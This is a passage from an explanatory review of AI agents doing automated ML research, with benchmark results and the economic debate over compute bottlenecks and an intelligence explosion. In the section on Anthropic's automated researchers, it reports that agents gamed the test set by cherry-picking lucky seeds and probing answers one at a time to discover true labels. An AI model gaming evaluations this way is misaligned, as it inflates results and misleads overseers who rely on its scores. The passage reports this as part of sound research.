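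Centaur's lead over TPE is about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds. In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, and on about 30% of trials the language model can read CMA-ES's current state and replace the proposal. In one case the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to a type of attention that needs less memory. CMA-ES would have had to find both changes by trial and error.

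Yet in the run the team examined closely, the language model proposed 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no better on average than those of CMA-ES. The model's proposals may still have helped by moving CMA-ES towards better regions. The choice of model may also matter less than the table suggests. A tiny Qwen model that made only 10% of the proposals reached 0.9744, close to the result with Opus, though on only two seeds.

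The study is an incomplete test of Karpathy's reply. The agents had no internet access or other tools, and they were compared with hyperparameter optimisers, whereas he had been talking about architecture search. The 24 hours also exclude the time the language models took to produce their proposals, which favours the agents. By autumn 2026, researchers were testing newer models.

### Default settings and short searches

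A language model's early lead can also come from the default configuration the search starts with. In June 2026 Rodrigues and colleagues tested an advisor built on Claude Haiku, alongside the tabular searches described earlier. Like many such systems, theirs evaluates a default configuration before asking the model for suggestions, so the advisor's entire lead on the first trial comes from that default.

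Over the rest of the 12 trials, the model's own proposals added 0.4 points, but they added nothing on new data. When random search also started from the default, the advisor led by 0.2 points after two trials, had no lead after five and was 0.37 points behind after 12.

The result depended partly on the model. Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the test with seven models. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, reached 89.9% after 12 proposals, about what random search reached in 40 trials without the default. Almost all of the difference between the models came from the vehicle-recognition dataset, where these two found a much better configuration and the other five stayed near the default. The models all tied on the other seven datasets.

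*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested even shorter searches on 30 tasks taken from published research code. Each method had five trials after a shared baseline run. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means matching the published result.

| Method | Score of the fifth trial | Score of the best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
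| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

The main results compare the methods on their fifth trial, which makes the agents look far better than random search because the fifth trial of a random search is a single random draw. Random search is normally used by keeping the best of its trials. When every method is scored on its best trial, GPT-5.5 and random search are statistically tied, though Sonnet still has a clear lead in its single run. TPE had little chance to learn because it also begins with random draws.

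This benchmark also roughly measures how much an agent learns from its own results. When Huai and colleagues hid the outcomes of earlier trials from an open model, Qwen3-32B, its score on the fifth trial fell from 0.148 to 0.052. About two-thirds of its gain therefore depended on feedback, and the rest came from the baseline run and the model's training.

### Newer models on the autoresearch task

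The closest thing to a repeat of Ferreira and colleagues' study with newer models had a very different result. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used Karpathy's code with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but changed the goal from minimizing loss to minimizing one measure of resource use, such as memory or training time, while keeping the model below 1.05 bits per byte. There were nine such targets, and each search could run up to 100 experiments, with ten minutes of training per experiment.

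Some of the agents worked in teams or evolved populations of programs. The simplest, called Sequential Search, made one change at a time and kept it if it helped. The table compares Sequential Search with TPE on five of the targets.

| Cost to minimise | Starting program | TPE | Sequential Search, Opus 5 | Sequential Search, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
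| Training text (million tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 224 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 330 |
| Arithmetic per token (million operations) | 239 | 100 | 57 | 75 |
| Peak memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

All six agents that used Opus 5 beat TPE on all nine targets. Several of the GPT-6 Astra agents were weaker, and TPE beat some of them on individual targets.

The agents' main advantage was probably their wider search space. TPE could only adjust a predefined list of hyperparameters. In the search for a smaller model, agents rewrote the network so that all eight layers shared one set of weights, with a learned adjustment at each depth, which no setting of TPE's hyperparameters could produce. The experiment shows what code editing can add, but not whether the agents choose trials better than TPE within the same space. Chen and colleagues used one training seed and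 didn't include random search.

The goal of the search also matters. Chen and colleagues count only two architectural changes in Karpathy's own search for a lower loss, which suggests that most of the 20 improvements were more familiar adjustments.

Sequential Search came second overall with both models, ahead of several far more elaborate systems. But the way agents organise their work can affect how many experiments they need. Four systems using Opus 5 and the same search space cut the training time to 270 seconds. The quickest needed 12 experiments and the slowest 99, about eight times as many. Each system ran only once per target, so luck may account for part of this difference.

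The gains from ten-minute trials didn't last in longer training. Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour. After 30 minutes, one had reached a score that took the starting program nearly 48 minutes. But by the end of the hour, the starting program had overtaken all six. At least two of the winners had learning rates that fell to almost zero within half an hour, which suited the short trials but left little room for later improvement.

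The individual ideas were more durable. In a new search with hour-long runs, an agent could select and adapt discoveries from all the earlier searches. Its model reached 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930 for the starting program with the same number of parameters.

### Changing the training algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often agents try anything more ambitious than tuning. It gave agents ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm to improve. An agent had four hours on one GPU to experiment, using a proxy score that took little compute. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agent had never used.

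On their scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the algorithm the project came with, and 1 is the best value the measure can take. For a task that prunes weights from a language model, they use the logarithm of perplexity. Cutting perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 therefore scores

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\ln 53.4 - \ln 16.2}{\ln 53.4} \approx 0.37.$$

Across 290 attempts, the average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5, the best system, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent's version did worse than the original or produced no usable model. The averages are low partly because of the scale, since a perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word with certainty.

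Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 141 altered only things like training length, hyperparameters and which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example through a new loss function or better training signals. Their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems attempted such changes more often, so part of this gap reflects differences between the agents. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

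Some of the best results came from redefining the task. In the original project for a puzzle game, a model trained by trial and error solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles with known solutions and trained the model to imitate those solutions, and their models solved every test puzzle. In the pruning task, one agent added training after the pruning and cut perplexity to about 13. The original procedure involves no training, so the two results didn't use equal compute.

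One agent also found a way to make its own trials about 500 times faster. Its task was to average the weights of 72 image classifiers, and scoring each combination took about 190 seconds. The agent cut this to 0.38 seconds by loading all the weights into GPU memory and preparing the images in advance. Most of the large gains in the history of architecture search also came from reducing the compute time per trial, but people designed those methods.

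Comparisons that count only GPU-hours leave out the cost of running the language model. At the highest reasoning setting, the median four-hour session with OpenAI's models cost $34.60, or almost $9 an hour on top of the cost of the GPU.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen and colleagues compared agents directly with people, on a problem that Anthropic considers important for controlling future AI systems. The task is to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

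$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model with true labels 80% and the new method 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in compute and model use.

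The result is striking, but it doesn't give a speed-up factor. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and nobody matched the two groups on compute or number of experiments. The agents could also submit predictions to the test set as often as they liked, so it effectively became a validation set. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one answer at a time to discover the true labels.

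The best method also worked on other data, in both mathematics and coding, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

The agents also progressed faster and ended with a higher score when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

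## The dispute over whether better experiment choice can replace compute

If programs take over AI research, a company could have far more researchers than today without more chips. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion to follow, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Others expect the automated researchers to spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. They disagree largely about how far thinking can replace experiments.

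### Why more researchers might not help much

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the sceptical case in 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They argue that thought and experimental data are complements in research, so adding more of one helps less and less while the other stays fixed. Of the software fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They accept that this coincidence doesn't show how strong the bottleneck is, and say they know of no good estimate for AI, so they use one from American manufacturing.

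Tom Davidson turned the argument into numbers before disputing it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ is one half. The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily one input replaces the other. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^\rho$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and with compute fixed the pace can never exceed

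$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. The manufacturing estimate is 0.7, which Davidson rounds to $\rho = -0.4$. That gives a ceiling of about 5.7 times today's pace, while $\rho = -0.2$ gives 32. The formula also shows how quickly the pace approaches each ceiling:

| Increase in research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
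|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 19.9 | 65.6 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

With the manufacturing figure, a thousandfold increase in labour gets most of the way to the ceiling, and a further hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. If ideas also get harder to find, progress then slows.

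### Davidson's case for a looser limit

Davidson thinks $\rho$ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues, in part, that studies of factory data are a poor guide. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies often varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without measuring whether they became cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful.

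He argues more specifically that laboratories need experiments rather than compute itself, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. With abundant labour, he expects them to run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimise all the software involved. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of a smaller experiment. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which is how he arrives at −0.2.

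The argument depends heavily on this last step, which rests on judgement. Davidson talked to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, but he didn't measure any of the savings, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. He also says that values between −0.2 and 0 make little difference in the early stages, but by the formula, results across that range already differ threefold after a thousandfold increase in labour.

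A sceptic can also reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If the sceptic were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

Anson Ho gives another explanation for that decade in the 2026 Epoch AI article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Much of the measured progress may have come from running a few older ideas at larger scale. In one study Ho discusses, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If most progress works like this, it will slow without more training compute, no matter how well researchers choose their experiments.

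Ho is cautious about this evidence because the study extrapolates its results by five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and improvements in data may not face the same bottleneck. The example is also weaker evidence against small experiments than it first appears. The transformer performed better at both sizes, so a small trial would have picked the right design and only underestimated its lead. The greater risk is that a small trial would lead researchers to reject an idea that only helps large models.

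The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks, but gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size if AI research is automated.

### Two estimates from four AI companies

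Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. They collected estimates of staff, wages, compute and GPU prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, its ratio of research compute $K$ to staff $H$ should follow

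$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. With $\sigma = 0.7$, the company buys five times as much compute per person, so it spends half as much on compute relative to wages. With $\sigma = 2$, it buys 100 times as much and spends ten times as much.

Compute became far cheaper, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

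They then measured compute in near-frontier experiments, dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Experiments took a growing share of spending even as their price rose, which suggests that researchers and experiments are complements, and the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

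The estimates conflict because they make different assumptions about whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of near-frontier runs. The data can't show which assumption is right, because Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount.

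Even that one ratio is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. This estimate and the earlier ratio may be based on different definitions of training.

The choice of model matters a great deal. If $\sigma$ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's equations allow an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also cause one, which they find fairly implausible. Both also worked on the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive and proposes giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

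### Measuring research taste

Research taste is skill in judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. It is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. Its forecast assumes that faster coding alone would soon bring sharply diminishing returns, because hardware and waiting times limit the number of experiments. In the scenario, progress then depends on AI systems that choose experiments better than people do. Davidson cites a survey done for the same team in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times.

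TastyBench was an early, indirect attempt to measure research taste in language models. Parv Mahajan and colleagues asked models to rank 38 published papers on reinforcement learning for language models, and compared the rankings with how quickly each paper gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. But no people took the test, and citations partly reflect fashion, so the result doesn't show that the models had worse taste than researchers.

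*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured the effect of taste on compute. It used eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model, and 24 recruited experts. Each expert or model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, and the same coding agent did all the programming. Each had 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Scores are speed-up factors relative to the best expert on each task, a comparison that most AutoML papers lack.

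Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The calculation tends to exaggerate differences because it counts the weaker run's whole budget, even if its score stopped improving earlier. If an expert with a 40-hour budget reaches their final score after 20 hours, a model that reaches the same score in 20 hours and later beats it gets a factor of 2, even though the two were equally fast up to that point.

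Since December 2025, the best models' speed-up factor has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months. A small lead in quality can produce a large speed-up factor, so the models' discoveries aren't necessarily improving as fast as the factor.

The models won without much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found no component new to the literature in those or in the human submissions. The stronger models mostly combined known methods, as the experts did, but the experts were better at telling a real gain from noise. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured the variation between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

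The most direct way to replace compute with thought is to predict an experiment's result instead of running it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that when recent models were given the earlier results from a run, their predictions of the next score were about halfway between a naive guess (no change) and the limit set by noise. It also cites earlier work in which models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance.

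Choosing a problem is a different skill, which TasteVal doesn't test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from language-model agents with the papers that researchers went on to publish, and the agents fell well short of the human community. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap. In *rTaste* (2026), a team of agents didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. These results suggest that running more copies of an agent does little to improve taste. But comparing proposals with later papers penalises good ideas that researchers ignored.

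Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in a general index of AI capability has recently raised research productivity by about 9%, while self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15%. Their estimate leaves out taste in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn include it and, assuming that their own trend also holds in frontier laboratories, find that progress could become self-sustaining if AI directed every experiment. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress couldn't become self-sustaining once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. They call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks used one GPU and had clear, quick scores. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's factor fell by about half, but the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks.

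### Three readings of the AutoML record

Neither Davidson nor Erdil and Barnett discuss AutoML, so the connections drawn here between its results and their arguments are not theirs.

The fall in the compute needed for architecture search supports Davidson. Within about a year, researchers cut the reported compute for a cell search from 2,000 GPU-days to 4 or less, using ideas rather than extra chips. Hyperband saved compute by stopping runs early and μTransfer by tuning smaller models, and Davidson lists both kinds of saving. If one small field could cut compute by a factor of several hundred so quickly, a huge automated workforce might find similar savings throughout AI research.

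But those researchers were starting from an extremely wasteful method, and they reduced the compute needed for only one step of research. The low-compute searches reached about the same accuracy as the high-compute ones, often using scores that ranked architectures poorly. The saving also can't be repeated, because once a search takes 4 GPU-days, eliminating it saves only 4 more.

The comparisons with random search support the sceptics. If good choices could replace much compute, programs designed to choose well should have easily beaten random search. In the popular architecture spaces they barely did, and on the 117 tuning problems of 2016, random search with twice as many trials beat Bayesian optimisation. ENAS's controller chose well only when it had accurate scores, which take compute to produce. This is a small-scale example of the complementarity that Erdil and Barnett describe.

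However, random search in a well-designed space already benefits a lot from the judgment of the people who designed it. In wider spaces with harder targets, choosing experiments well helped far more, by up to a factor of 121 in the 2020 contest. Frontier research probably resembles the wider spaces, because it has no list of mostly decent options.

The last reading is that the old results are weak evidence about capable agents. A Gaussian process can't debug a failed run or suggest a design outside its search space. The performance of a program that can only adjust 14 settings would be a poor measure of human scientists, and the same applies to agents. Agents that could rewrite the code have since cut a model's memory use to about a tenth of the level TPE reached, and in TasteVal the best model was more efficient than experts.

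This is a good reason not to treat the old speed-ups as an upper limit, but the old results are still relevant. On the autoresearch task, the best code-editing agent only tied with TPE. Agents also depend on proxies, as the older programs did. The programs that won in ten-minute trials fell behind the original within an hour of training, and choosing better among ten-minute trials wouldn't necessarily have prevented that.

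New results may not settle the dispute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about whether automation would make AI progress accelerate or plateau. It found that each camp could explain away contrary evidence. For example, a sceptic can say that the tasks AI has automated so far are unusually easy to specify and score. That description fits nearly everything in AutoML, where a program always had a number to improve.

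### If half the experiments become 20 times cheaper

A simple example shows why even a large saving may have a modest effect. Suppose a laboratory has 100 GPU-days of research compute. It spends 50 on small exploratory runs and 50 on large runs that check whether the results hold up. Then someone makes the small runs 20 times cheaper, roughly the gain that Hyperband achieved over random search on image networks. The same set of experiments now takes

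$$\frac{50}{20} + 50 = 52.5 \text{ GPU-days},$$

so the laboratory gets $100/52.5$, or about 1.9 times, as much experimental output from each GPU-day. Even if the small runs were free, the factor would be only 2. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Toner and colleagues use as one model of automated research: the part that doesn't speed up limits the whole.

The 1.9 assumes that the laboratory still wants small and large runs in the old proportion. It would probably change the mix once one kind became so much cheaper. The best new mix depends on how well small runs can replace large ones. If $s$ is the elasticity of substitution between the two, the CES formula gives a gain of

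$$G = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 20^{\,s-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{1/(s-1)}.$$

| Elasticity between small and large runs | Share of compute on small runs afterwards | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 5% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 29% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 95% | 10.5 |
| Perfect substitutes | 100% | 20 |

Reallocating compute can therefore raise the gain from 1.9 to as much as 20, but the direction of the shift depends on the elasticity. If small runs are a poor substitute for large ones, the laboratory should move compute towards the large runs, because all the small runs it needs now take very little compute. If small runs are a good substitute, it should move nearly all its compute to them.

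A gain of $G$ works like having $G$ times as much compute, so it raises Davidson's ceiling by the same factor, unless $\rho$ already accounts for savings of this kind. With $\rho = -0.4$, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to about 11 if the mix of small and large runs stays fixed, and to about 59 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.

The laboratory can't choose the elasticity, and a wrong guess about it could waste a lot of compute. In Bello and colleagues' experiments, 10-epoch runs favoured the wrong way of enlarging a ResNet. A laboratory that moved 95% of its compute to 10-epoch runs would have gathered a lot of evidence for the wrong design.
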